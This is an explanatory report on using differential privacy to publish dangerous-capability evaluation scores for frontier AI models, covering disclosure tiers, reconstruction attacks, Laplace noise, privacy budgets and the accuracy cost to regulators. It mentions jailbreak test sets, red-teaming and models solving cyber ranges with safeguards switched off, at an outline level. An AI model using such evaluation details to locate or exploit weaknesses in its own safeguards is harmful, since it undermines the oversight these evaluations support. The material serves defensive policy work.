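# Differential privacy for publishing dangerous-capability evaluation results

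## What do dangerous-capability evaluations reveal, and who sees the results?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause large-scale harm, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon or breaking into a company network without human help. AI developers, government institutes and private testing firms run these tests on the most capable ("frontier") models. They publish some of the results, often in a model report or system card, and withhold the rest. Regulators, researchers and customers need the results to judge whether a model is safe to release, but someone planning an attack can also read whatever is published.

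Differential privacy is a mathematical technique developed for a similar problem with data about people. A statistical office that wants to publish averages without exposing anyone's data adds random noise to each figure, with enough noise that the published figure would be almost as likely if any one person's record had been different. An evaluator could do the same to a test score. Whether this would help depends on what the score is computed from and which part of it must stay secret.

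### Four kinds of test

The simplest dangerous-capability evaluation is a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions, called items, with a rule for scoring the answers. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity group SecureBio, asks models to work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 model scored 59% on a version with a single right answer per question. Benchmarks can be small, such as the private set of 33 questions about biological weapons in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.

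An agent task gives the model tools and a goal and lets it act over many steps. The most demanding agent tasks in cybersecurity are cyber ranges, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds as simulated networks of machines with weaknesses that an attacker can chain together. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. An item here could be a whole attempt or a single step, and anyone who wants to hide "one record" has to decide which first.

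In red-teaming, testers search for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Developers can then turn the attacks that work into a reusable, scored test. For example, OpenAI reported in *path to astra* that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without an AI model, often with participants assigned at random as in a drug trial. It comes closest to answering the main question, which is whether the model would help someone trying to do harm, but it also produces data about the participants.

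Tables of published results are usually short. The one below adds scores from *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by Irregular, a testing firm whose FrontierCyber suite gives models hacking challenges on real systems.

| Test | Model | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, single answer | o3 | 59% |
| FrontierCyber, 226 challenges | GPT-6 Astra | 86 solved |
| FrontierCyber, 226 challenges | GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 solved |
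| The Last Ones, 10 attempts | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 completed; average 22 of 32 steps |
| OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests | Astra | 91.5% of requests refused |

Each line summarises a grid that the evaluator holds. The grid has a row for every item and a column for every model, and each cell records whether the model solved the item, or in how many of its runs it did. GPT-6 Astra's 86 is the total of its column. Regulators mostly read these totals, while most of what an attacker could use is in the grid and the text of the items.

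The totals are already uncertain by several points before an evaluator adds any noise for secrecy. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, 2026 guidance from the AAIMES Network, an international network of government testing bodies, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly and has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. The interval is the range of scores to expect from other sets of similar questions. A second model that answers 87 correctly might be no better than the first.

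### Five things that may be secret

An evaluator who hesitates to publish may be protecting any of five things, and a method that hides one may not hide the others.

Most obviously, an evaluation can reveal the content of its questions. A test of weapons knowledge has to contain weapons knowledge, often with correct answers attached. Harmless questions may also need to be kept secret, because developers train new models on text from the internet, and a model trained on the questions will score well without having the skill. Evaluators call this contamination.

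A model's results can be sensitive even if the evaluator publishes none of the questions. Suppose the evaluator publishes only a list of topics, each marked pass or fail. A reader who learns that the model fails at planning but reliably fixes failed laboratory procedures knows what to ask it for.

An evaluation also supports a finding, which is a conclusion about the model as a whole, such as that it outperforms experts at troubleshooting virology experiments or that it has reached the threshold at which its developer promised stronger safeguards. Removing one question from the test almost never changes the finding, so hiding the finding is a very different problem from hiding the answer to a single question.

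The identity of the model or company can be sensitive even when the finding is not. A report that one leading model gives usable help warns everyone, but if it names the model, people seeking that help also learn which one to use. Companies also have commercial reasons to prefer anonymity.

Finally, evaluations can reveal information about the people who took part: volunteers in uplift studies, red-teamers, graders, and the experts whose scores serve as the human baseline with which the model's scores are compared. There may be only a handful of them, with rare skills, so describing their training and workplace can come close to naming them.

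### Who sees what

In *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (March 2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, proposes three tiers for sharing information about tests of biological capability. Tier 1 is public and covers the research question, the general method, the models tested, the participants' expertise, harmless example tasks and an outline of the main findings. Tier 2 is for trusted networks, meaning government agencies, other developers and known researchers, and adds the full threat model (who might do what, and how), the detailed methods and the detailed analysis. Tier 3 covers specific vulnerabilities, training data and private test sets, and is for those who can act on a problem, chiefly the developer and in some cases a government agency. A vulnerability can be shared more widely after it is fixed, or after a set time such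 as 12 months.

The five secrets fit these tiers roughly as follows.

| What may be secret | Where it goes by default | What can change that |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the items | Harmless examples in Tier 1; private test sets in Tier 3 | Hazardous examples move to Tier 2 or 3 |
| Which items a model solved | Detailed results in Tier 2; specific vulnerabilities in Tier 3 | Some detail can go public in outline |
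| The finding | Tier 1, in outline | A finding that confirms a new threat or an open vulnerability stays private |
| Identity of the model | Tier 1 | Evaluators may withhold the name if the results would significantly raise biological risk |
| People who took part | Expertise and training in Tier 1 | Some groups may keep the profile general |

Most of these exceptions follow from one rule, that the tier may depend on the result. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some experts want more openness from a developer that claims its model lacks a capability, because outsiders should be able to check the claim and there is less to hide. When a model has crossed a threshold, researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish little more than an overall risk level.

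That is sensible in any single case, but a disclosure rule that depends on the result can leak the result, because readers can learn the rule. If a developer's last three reports gave scores and the fourth gives only a risk level, readers can infer something from the missing scores, possibly the very thing the developer wanted to keep quiet.

The Forum's scheme allows wider sharing only where there is high confidence that it will do no harm. The AAIMES Network of government testers instead makes transparency the default, with exceptions for datasets with safety-critical content, insights from adversarial testing that would help an attacker, and test sets at risk of contamination. The public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies get more under controls, and the developer may get everything, including the vulnerabilities it needs to fix. The two schemes would probably lead to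 the same decisions about most documents.

Beyond the tiers, the network's guidance advises that decisions about adversarial results should follow "careful analysis of what could be inferred from the shared information", but it offers no method for that analysis. Differential privacy is a candidate because it quantifies how much a release can reveal about one record.

### How much detail reports contain

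*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets a standard for what a public report on chemical and biological benchmarks should contain. It draws on comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups: the threat the test is meant to help assess, how the test was built and graded, how the testers drew out the model's abilities, how the model performed, how humans performed, and what the developer concluded. A report should give the number of items and runs, a measure of uncertainty, and at least one example item, with dangerous parts redacted where necessary.

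It should also say in advance what a score would mean. In one invented example, an evaluator registers beforehand that a score under 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level laboratory troubleshooting. A score of 60% or more would only call for further testing. Noise is most likely to change a decision like this when the score is near the threshold.

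If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer can give it to an independent body, such as a government institute, which vouches for it in the report. This complies with STREAM, which covers only the reporting, so an honest report of a poor test can score well.

Reed and two colleagues, all of whom also worked on STREAM, applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These reports were among the most detailed of spring 2025, and their developers wrote them before STREAM existed. Only 23 of STREAM's 28 criteria can apply at once, because some are alternatives to one another. Of those 23, 16 were each met at least partly by one or more reports, including 8 that were each met in full by at least one. No report met the other 7.

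Individual tests did worse than that composite. The best-documented benchmark in each report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for o3, 11 of 23 for Opus 4, and 5 of 19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the three reports printed an example question, fully explained how the testers drew out the model's best performance, or specified which results would have overturned its conclusions. Three reports are a small sample, and Reed and colleagues have the impression that reporting has become more detailed over time.

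### The dispute over detail

Two of Reed and colleagues' cases show how missing detail can mislead readers. The o3 report gave scores of 59% for both o3 and its predecessor o1 on the easier, single-answer version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which looks like no progress. When SecureBio later ran both models on its recommended version, which requires picking out every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The Gemini report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human expert scores from other publications and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest, though the human scores for one test came from a harder version.

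Neither developer had printed a wrong number. The numbers were exact, and readers could still draw the wrong conclusion from them.

Safety results that only the developer sees may also be hard to trust. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulated emissions tests and Merck's concealment of worrying data about its drug Vioxx as examples of safety evidence that served the company holding it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that giving outside evaluators access to internal results and methods helps them find blind spots and badly set thresholds, and makes it harder for developers to present only their favourable runs. Outside evaluators currently often get limited information that they cannot verify, and only days to work with it.

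But publishing results can create what the Frontier Model Forum calls information and attention hazards. An information hazard is a fact that helps an attacker directly. An attention hazard draws people toward something dangerous. For example, a report that a model is surprisingly good at one step of making a weapon could point people toward that step even if it contains nothing usable. A complete account of jailbreak tests is more directly dangerous because it would be a set of instructions. Charnock and colleagues accept that evaluators with deep access could leak ways around a model's safeguards, but judge that technical and legal controls can probably contain the risk.

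The reasons for and against disclosure conflict most over elicitation, the prompts, tools and extra training that testers use to get the best out of a model. Outsiders can learn little from a low score unless they know how hard the testers tried, but a description of the testers' methods would also show malicious users how to get more from the model. Many of the Forum's experts wanted elicitation methods made public, but there was too little agreement to put them in Tier 1.

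There are worked numerical examples of the problems caused by missing detail. The evidence for the attention hazard is weaker. The Forum's brief and the network's guidance cite no case in which a published evaluation result led someone to a misuse route, so the size of the hazard is a matter of expert judgement. The lack of cases is hardly evidence against the hazard, because an attacker who took a hint from a system card would have no reason to announce it.

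### A result published by name

Evaluators sometimes publish an alarming finding exactly and name the model. On December 1, 2026, the UK's AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range. Unlike The Last Ones, this network had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in, according to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026).

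GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports median times and costs of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public can do with these models. A misconfiguration in the set-up also limits the results.

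Of the five secrets, AISI fully disclosed the finding and the identity of the models. In Constantin's account, AISI described how the models worked only in general terms, saying that they formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. This description is too general to help an intruder, though it is enough to alarm a network administrator.

The Forum's rule for biology might have favoured silence here, since the model had crossed a threshold, but there was little left to conceal. GPT-6.2 Astra was already on sale, and OpenAI had rated its cyber capability "Critical" at launch two weeks earlier. Publishing could also help defenders, who can patch and monitor once they know what is coming. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises organisations on defence, used the moment to publish *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*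 (2026). It is less clear what a hospital or a city could do within a week of learning that a model had become good at virology, which may explain some of the greater caution about biological results.

### What regulators need from a result

Regulators want to know whether a model has crossed a threshold that should trigger stronger safeguards or delay a release. For Zero Energy, AISI said the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating. This yes-or-no answer needs very little information, and it can stay correct despite a good deal of noise if the score is far from the threshold.

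They also want the trend, because rules and defences take time to prepare. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's conclusion from earlier in 2026 that the length of cyber tasks frontier models can complete on their own has been doubling "on the order of months, not years". AISI, which tracks such trends in its Frontier AI Trends Report, added that this evidence could not show when models would reach particular thresholds. Measuring a trend requires many results from many models, often on the same items, so each new point is another release of information about the same underlying records.

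The third need is to know whether a developer's own claim is true, and a score alone, whether noisy or exact, cannot show that. An outsider has to see the test items, the elicitation and the individual runs, or rely on someone who has seen them. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI therefore calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access to models and to information about them, though Charnock and colleagues point out that it does not specify what access is appropriate.

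As of December 2026, no developer, institute or testing firm appears to have published dangerous-capability scores under differential privacy. The Forum's brief and the network's guidance do not mention adding noise. Both schemes control which facts go to which audience, and evaluators following either one add no deliberate error to what they release.

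## What does differential privacy promise, and how does it add noise?

Differential privacy grew out of the discovery that if an organisation publishes enough ordinary statistics, accurately enough, readers can work out the records behind them. A reader may be able to work out a single evaluation result in this way. Suppose a report says that a model solved 83 of 100 items, and an appendix says that it solved 82 of the 99 items other than question 47, which the evaluator considers too hazardous to share. Neither total alone reveals whether the model solved question 47, but subtracting one from the other shows that it did.

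### From totals back to single results

Dinur and Nissim (2003) proved in *Revealing information while preserving privacy* that adding a little error to each figure does not reliably stop this. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the proof for an attacker who knows everything about each record except one secret bit. In an evaluation, the attacker might know each item's topic, format and difficulty, and the secret bit would be whether the model solved it. The attacker collects answers, each correct to within some margin, to questions of the form "how many items with this property did the model solve?"

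In a brute-force version of the attack, the attacker gets a noisy count of the solved items in every possible subset, then looks for any list of solved and unsolved items that fits all the counts to within the margin of error. The number of solved items that this list wrongly marks as unsolved can be at most twice the margin. If it were higher, the true count and the list's count for the subset of those items would differ by more than two margins, so they could not both be within one margin of the published count. The same limit applies to unsolved items marked as solved, so the total number of mistakes is at most four times the margin. With 100 items and counts accurate to within 5, the attacker gets at least 80 items right.

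That is not impressive for a model that solved 83 items, since marking every item "solved" would get 83 right. But if the answers are accurate to within 1, the attacker makes at most 4 mistakes.

For a 100-item test, the brute-force attack needs 2^100 answers, which is too many to publish. Dinur and Nissim also found an efficient attack that uses randomly chosen subsets of the items, and the number of answers it needs is only proportional to the number of items. It works when the error in each answer is well below the square root of the number of items, which is 10 for this test. Published tables of evaluation results usually contain too few totals for this attack, but subtraction needs only two.

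These attacks also work in practice. Some of the same researchers broke successive versions of Diffix, a commercial system designed to answer statistical questions without exposing anyone. A larger demonstration by the US Census Bureau in 2018 led it to adopt differential privacy for products of the 2020 census. Cohen and colleagues quote the textbook lesson that "overly accurate answers to too many questions" destroy privacy.

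### The definition

How much error is enough, then? In 2006 Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, answered this by first defining what it means for a release to reveal little about one record. They call two datasets neighbours if they differ in a single record. A publishing method M that involves some randomness is ε-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours x and x′ and every set S of possible outputs,

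Pr(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(x′) ∈ S)

The left side is the chance that the published output falls in S when the data are x, and the right side is e^ε times the same chance when the data are x′. The rule also holds with x and x′ swapped, so changing one record can raise or lower the chance of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. That factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, and at ε = 1 it is e itself, about 2.72.

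The rule has to cover every possible output, because being close on average is not enough. Dwork and colleagues give the example of a method that picks one record at random and publishes it exactly. If one result out of 100 changes, the method behaves differently only one time in 100, but every release still exposes some record completely. The definition excludes this method because "question 47: solved" appears with probability 1 in 100 if the model solved question 47 and probability zero if it failed, and no multiple of zero reaches 1 in 100.

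There are two common ways to define neighbours. In the 2006 paper, neighbouring datasets are the same size and differ in one record. In the updated version by Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), one dataset has one more record than the other. Replacing a record means removing one and adding another, so a method that guarantees ε for adding or removing a record may guarantee only a weaker 2ε for replacing one. Replacement suits a test better because the number of items is usually public. In the example that follows, the test always has 100 items, and neighbours differ in whether the model solved one of them.

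### How much noise to add

The noise has to cover the largest change that one record could make to a statistic, which Dwork and colleagues call the statistic's sensitivity. If f is the calculation that produces the statistic, the sensitivity is the greatest difference between f(x) and f(x′) over all pairs of neighbours x and x′. If f counts solved items, changing one result moves the count by 1, so the sensitivity is 1. If f adds up marks and each item is worth up to 5, the sensitivity is 5. Sensitivity is a worst case over all possible data, so an evaluator can calculate it before running the test and safely announce it.

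The Laplace mechanism publishes f(x) plus a random number from the Laplace distribution, whose density at y is

e^(−|y|/b) / (2b)

The curve has a sharp peak at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides. The scale b sets its width, and the mechanism uses b = sensitivity/ε. The noise averages zero, so it does not systematically push scores up or down. Its standard deviation is √2 × b. (The 2006 paper gives it as b, a slip that does not affect the proof.)

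To see why this satisfies the definition, take any figure t that the evaluator might publish. Its density is proportional to e^(−|t − f(x)|/b) if the data are x, and to e^(−|t − f(x′)|/b) if they are x′. Dividing the first by the second gives

e^((|t − f(x′)| − |t − f(x)|) / b)

The inner bracket is the difference between t's distance from f(x′) and its distance from f(x). This difference is at most the distance between f(x′) and f(x), which for neighbours is at most the sensitivity. So the ratio is at most e^(sensitivity/b), which is e^ε when b = sensitivity/ε. Because this bound holds at every t, it also holds for every set of outputs.

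The amount of noise a count needs does not depend on the number of items. A count over 100 items needs the same noise as a count over 10 million people, so the noise distorts the results of a short test far more than those of a census.

### Telling 83 from 82

Suppose the model solved 83 of the 100 items and the evaluator chooses ε = 1, which gives the noise a scale of 1. The evaluator might publish 83.7 or 81.9, and the published figure will be within 3 of the true count 95% of the time. The table shows the probability of each range of published figures if the true count is 83, and if it is 82 because the model failed one more item.

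| Published figure | Chance if the count is 83 | Chance if the count is 82 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 80 | 2.5% | 6.8% | 0.37 |
| 80 to 82 | 15.9% | 43.2% | 0.37 |
| 82 to 83 | 31.6% | 31.6% | 1.00 |
| 83 to 85 | 43.2% | 15.9% | 2.72 |
| Above 85 | 6.8% | 2.5% | 2.72 |

The ratio of the two curves' heights always stays between 1/e and e. Even an extreme result of 90 favors 83 over 82 no more strongly than a result of 83.1 does, because above 83 both curves fall at the same proportional rate.

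By Bayes' rule, an adversary's odds after seeing the published figure are the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio. Suppose an adversary knows 99 of the results, 82 of them solved, and wants to learn the last one. An exact total would reveal it. If the adversary starts at even odds, a noisy total can raise the probability that the model solved the last item to at most 73%. A published figure of 82.7 would raise it to only 60%. The adversary's best rule is to guess "solved" whenever the figure is above 82.5, which is right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

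An adversary who starts at even odds can become at most 52.5% sure at ε = 0.1, 88% sure at ε = 2 and 99.3% sure at ε = 5. The guarantee limits only how much a belief can change, so an adversary who was already 90% sure can reach 96% at ε = 1.

Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, explain the 2020 census guarantees in terms of both beliefs and statistical tests. In the testing interpretation, ε limits how well any test can tell two neighbouring datasets apart. In the 100-item example, an adversary who accepts a 5% chance of declaring "solved" when the model failed the item will detect a solved item at most 13.6% of the time (5% multiplied by e).

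The odds bound applies if the adversary already knows the other results or thinks they are unrelated to the one in question. It does not stop anyone from learning a general fact and applying it to a particular case. For example, someone can use a study of smoking to infer a smoker's health risk, whether or not that smoker took part.

### Publishing more than one figure

*Differential Privacy* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) lists three properties that follow from the definition, whatever method an evaluator uses: composition, group privacy and immunity to post-processing.

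Differential privacy is immune to post-processing, which means that readers cannot weaken the guarantee by doing calculations on the published figure. They can round 83.7 to 84, turn it into a percentage or compare it with a 60% threshold, and ε stays the same. This is because any statement about the rounded figure is also a statement about the published one ("it rounds to 84" means "it was between 83.5 and 84.5"), and the definition covers every set of outputs.

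This works only if nobody consults the true score again after adding the noise. An evaluator might find some of the noisy figures embarrassing and redraw the noise until the result is within 1 of the true score. A published 83.5 would then be possible if the true score were 83 but not if it were 82, so a reader could rule out 82 with certainty.

Composition means that privacy losses add up. If an evaluator publishes two figures from the same records with independent noise, the chance of seeing both is the product of the two chances, so the two ratios multiply and the two values of ε add. Practitioners treat the total as a privacy budget. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of ten analyses at ε = 0.1 each, which together use a budget of 1. For counts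 of solved items, each analysis would need noise of scale 10.

The budget is necessary because readers can average noise away. If an evaluator published the count of 83 a hundred times, each time with fresh noise of scale 1, the average would have a standard deviation of only 0.14, and anyone could round it to get the true count. The total ε would be 100, which gives no meaningful protection. Repeating the same noisy figure would use no more of the budget than publishing it once.

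A breakdown can have a lower total ε than this suggests. If the 100 items fall into four topics and each item's topic is public, each result affects only one topic score. The evaluator can then add noise of scale 1 to each score, and the whole table still has ε = 1. A second table by difficulty would use every result again and bring the total to 2. The evaluator also has to fix the list of topics in advance and report all of them, including those where the model solved nothing, because a missing row reveals an exact zero without noise, as Near and Darais point out for tables of counts.

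Someone has to refuse further questions when the privacy budget runs out. In the method of Dwork and colleagues, the decision to refuse depends only on the sensitivity of the questions asked so far. Readers could calculate that themselves, so they learn nothing about the data from a refusal. Under the Frontier Model Forum's tiers, the decision to withhold a score can depend on the score, so readers may learn something about it from the fact that it was withheld.

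Group privacy extends the guarantee to datasets that differ in several records. If two datasets differ in k records, getting from one to the other takes k steps between neighbours. Each step can multiply the ratio by up to e^ε, so the guarantee weakens from ε to kε. With ε = 1 and five items that all test the same trick, the ratio can reach e^5, or about 148. An adversary who starts with even odds on whether the model has the trick could then become 99.3% sure of the answer. The evaluator could restore the original limit for the group by setting ε = 0.2 for single items, which means noise of scale 5.

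The weakening also makes the release useful. If ε were so small that changing all 100 results made little difference to the output, a model that solved nothing would get much the same published score as a model that solved everything. Dwork and colleagues conclude that ε cannot be much smaller than one divided by the number of records if a statistic is to be informative.

### Allowing a small chance of failure

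Many systems use a looser version of the definition, called (ε, δ)-differential privacy, which adds a small number δ to the right-hand side:

Pr(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(x′) ∈ S) + δ

The allowance δ lets an evaluator use noise from the normal (Gaussian) distribution. Normal noise cannot meet the original definition because its tails fall at an increasing rate, so an extreme figure can be arbitrarily more likely under one dataset than under its neighbour. The allowance covers the small probability of such figures.

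But δ also allows complete failures. Publishing one random record exactly violates the original definition, but it satisfies the looser one for a 100-item test if δ is 0.01. So δ has to be far smaller than one divided by the number of records. NIST's draft suggests that 0.00001 is reasonable in most cases where an analyst converts other guarantees to this form. Near and Darais prefer three newer variants, Rényi, zero-concentrated and Gaussian differential privacy, which rule out this kind of failure and also allow normally distributed noise.

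The choice of δ can also make a guarantee look better than it is. In one of the draft's examples, with the same noise, a single zero-concentrated guarantee converts to ε = 1.45 if δ is 0.01 and to ε = 4.39 if δ is 10^−20.

All these variants mainly help by requiring less noise when there are many statistics to publish. For a handful of statistics, Near and Darais see no significant improvement over the original definition. A typical evaluation report has few enough headline scores that the evaluators could use Laplace noise and leave δ out.

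### Who adds the noise

In the central model, which we have described so far, the evaluator sees every true result and adds noise once, to the total. This requires a curator whom everyone trusts with the raw data. In the local model, contributors randomise their own records before handing them over. Dwork and colleagues mention that companies have used the local model to collect data from web browsers and to learn about trends in users' behaviour.

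The simplest local method is randomised response. To get ε = 1 on the 100-item test, someone would report each result truthfully with probability 73% and flip it otherwise, since the ratio of 73 to 27 is about e. On average, 65 of the 100 items would then be reported as solved. An analyst who knows the flipping rate can correct for it and estimate the true count, but the estimate has a standard deviation of 9.6 items, compared with 1.4 when a trusted curator adds the noise.

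An evaluator that ran the test already holds the results, so it would make little sense to accept the local model's extra noise for its own scores. The local model is more useful when contributors do not trust whoever collects the figures, as might happen if competing AI companies sent their results to an industry body. In the central model, the raw grid still exists somewhere, and differential privacy offers no protection if someone steals it.

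### How to judge a claimed guarantee

An evaluator could truthfully say "we use differential privacy with ε = 1" and protect almost nothing. NIST wrote SP 800-226 (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) to help people assess such claims. It published the final version in March 2025 and said the changes from the draft were meant to make the wording clearer and more precise.

The first thing to check is ε. In their draft, Near and Darais describe a consensus that values up to 1 give strong protection in most cases. Many real systems use values between 1 and 20, and experiments have shown that the higher values in this range do not always protect people in practice. At ε = 20, the definition allows an adversary's odds to grow by a factor of up to about 485 million, though a particular attack may achieve far less.

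Near and Darais consider the unit of protection more important than ε in many ways. NIST's glossary lists it as the unit of privacy, defined as "the choice of definition for neighboring datasets". Near and Darais give the example of a coffee stand that sold 632 pumpkin spice lattes in October, 610 of them to one customer. If the unit is a single purchase, the noise hides whether the stand sold 632 lattes or 633, but an adversary may still be able to tell whether this customer bought fewer than 30 or more than 200. If the unit is a customer, the guarantee covers all 610 purchases together.

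The same choice arises with cyber ranges. Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones over its ten attempts. If AISI had published that average with ε = 1, the noise would have depended on the unit as follows.

| Unit of protection | Most that one unit can change the average | Scale of the noise at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One step in one attempt | 0.1 steps | 0.1 |
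| One whole attempt | 3.2 steps | 3.2 |
| All ten attempts by the model | 32 steps | 32 |

All three releases would have "ε = 1", but the noise would barely change the average in the first and would hide it in the third. The first would also protect very little, because steps in an attack depend on one another. A model that fails at step 12 may never reach step 13, so hiding a single step does not hide where the model got stuck.

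Near and Darais recommend checking whether a unit is large enough by writing down the two situations that an adversary wants to tell apart and seeing whether the corresponding datasets are neighbours. If the unit is an item, "the model solved question 47" and "the model failed question 47" are neighbours. "The model can plan an attack" and "the model cannot" almost certainly are not, because their datasets would differ on many items, so only the weaker limit for groups would apply.

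The unit also determines whether scores for successive models share a budget. If a record is one model's result on one item, each new model adds new records with their own budget. If a record is an item's whole row in the grid, covering every model tested on it, each new score uses up more of the same budget, and an institute tracking a trend will eventually have to stop publishing scores or retire the items.

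Evaluators should use well-tested software libraries, because home-made versions are easy to get wrong, and they should keep the raw data secure. They also need to account for every exact figure already published from the same data. If a developer's system card says that the model solved 83 of 100 items, a government institute doesn't protect that count by publishing a noisy value of 81.9 for the same run.

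## How much accuracy does the noise cost a regulator?

Regulators mostly compare a score with a threshold, so a good measure of the noise's effect is how many more wrong decisions they make with it than without it. They would make some wrong decisions even without noise, because any test contains only a sample of the questions an evaluator could have asked.

### One decision, worked through

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two private tests, one in chemistry and one in biology, with over 280 open-ended questions each. Suppose a model's true score on such a test is 65%, meaning it would correctly answer 65% of an unlimited supply of similar questions. A regulator demands stronger safeguards if the published score exceeds 60%. The regulator should demand them for this model, so it makes the wrong decision if the published score is 60% or lower.

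Sampling error alone can cause this. If the 280 questions are independent, the standard deviation of the score is

√(0.65 × 0.35 / 280) = 0.0285

or 2.85 percentage points. The threshold is 5 points below the true score, which is 1.75 standard deviations. A normal distribution has 4.0% of its probability below that point, so the regulator makes the wrong call about one time in 25 without any added noise.

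Now the evaluator adds Laplace noise with ε = 1, which has a standard deviation of 1.41 questions. Dividing by 280 gives 0.5 points. Independent errors combine through their squares, so the total error is

√(2.85² + 0.51²) = 2.90 points

The threshold is now 1.73 standard deviations away, and the chance of a wrong decision is 4.2%. The noise would cause two or three extra mistakes in a thousand such decisions.

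At ε = 0.1 the noise is ten times larger, about 5 points, and outweighs the sampling error. The normal approximation is no longer good enough, because Laplace noise is more often close to zero than normal noise with the same standard deviation. Let s be the sampling error in questions (7.98), b the scale of the noise (10) and c the margin above the threshold (14 questions, or 5% of 280). If Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, the chance of a wrong call is

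Φ(−c/s) + ½e^(s²/2b²) × [e^(−c/b) × Φ(c/s − s/b) − e^(c/b) × Φ(−c/s − s/b)]

The first term is the original 4.0%. The rest comes to 0.688 × (0.247 × 0.830 − 4.055 × 0.0054), or 12.6%. The total is about 17%, so the regulator would now be wrong about one time in six.

The table repeats the calculation for models closer to the threshold and further from it.

| True score | Wrong calls with the exact score | With ε = 1 | With ε = 0.1 |
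|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 37% | 37% | 42% |
| 65% | 4.0% | 4.2% | 17% |
| 70% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 4% |
| 80% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.2% |

For a model at 61%, a regulator's decision is little better than a guess even with the exact score, so noise can't reduce its accuracy much. At 80%, the margin is wide enough that the regulator can still decide correctly with the noisy score. Noise reduces accuracy most between these two levels, where the exact score would have been enough to decide correctly.

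Some real margins are wide enough that the noise would rarely change the result. The UK AI Security Institute puts its expert baseline for the biology questions at 38% and says the best models exceed it by up to 60%, for a score of about 61%. If the regulator asked only whether such a model beats the experts, and took the baseline as given, the answer would be wrong only about 0.1% of the time, even at ε = 0.1.

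Regulators can also adjust for the noise if they know its size. The AAIMES Network recommends that almost every evaluation include a confidence interval, and an evaluator can widen the interval to cover the noise. In the 280-question example, the 95% interval extends 5.6 points either side of the score without the added noise, 5.7 points at ε = 1, and about 12 points at ε = 0.1.

A regulator most worried about missing a dangerous model could lower the threshold instead. At ε = 0.1, the regulator would have to act on any published score above about 55% to bring the miss rate back down to 4%. Developers would then face more false alarms. A model with a true score of 50% would trigger the safeguards 18% of the time, whereas with exact scores and the original threshold it almost never would.

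In a similar comparison for the US census, *Policy Impacts of Statistical Uncertainty and Privacy* reports that existing errors in census data cause far more misallocation of education funding than a possible differentially private mechanism would add.

### Twenty tasks instead of 280

Agent tasks are expensive to build and run, so an agent evaluation may have only 20. The noise on the count is still 1.41 tasks, but that is now 7 percentage points of the score. Sampling error also rises, to 10.7 points, but more slowly, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, while the noise in the score is inversely proportional to the number of tasks.

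With 20 tasks and the same true score of 65% and threshold of 60%, a regulator makes the wrong call 32% of the time using the exact score, 34% at ε = 1 and 46% at ε = 0.1. These figures treat the score as continuous. In practice, a model often solves exactly 12 of the 20 tasks, which puts it right at the threshold, and a regulator who acts only above 60% would be wrong 40% of the time with exact scores. So ε = 1 does little harm here either, but mainly because 20 tasks are too few to reliably distinguish 65% from 60% even without noise.

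A stronger model, with a true score of 85%, gives a fairer test. The regulator decides wrongly less than 1% of the time with the exact score and between 1% and 2% of the time at ε = 1. At ε = 0.1 the error rate is 31%, which is too high for the published score to be useful.

The noise equals the sampling error when ε is √2 divided by the standard deviation of the count. For a true score of 65%, that happens at ε = 0.18 with 280 questions and at ε = 0.66 with 20 tasks. An evaluator can estimate this value before the test from a rough guess at the score, and it seems a sensible starting point.

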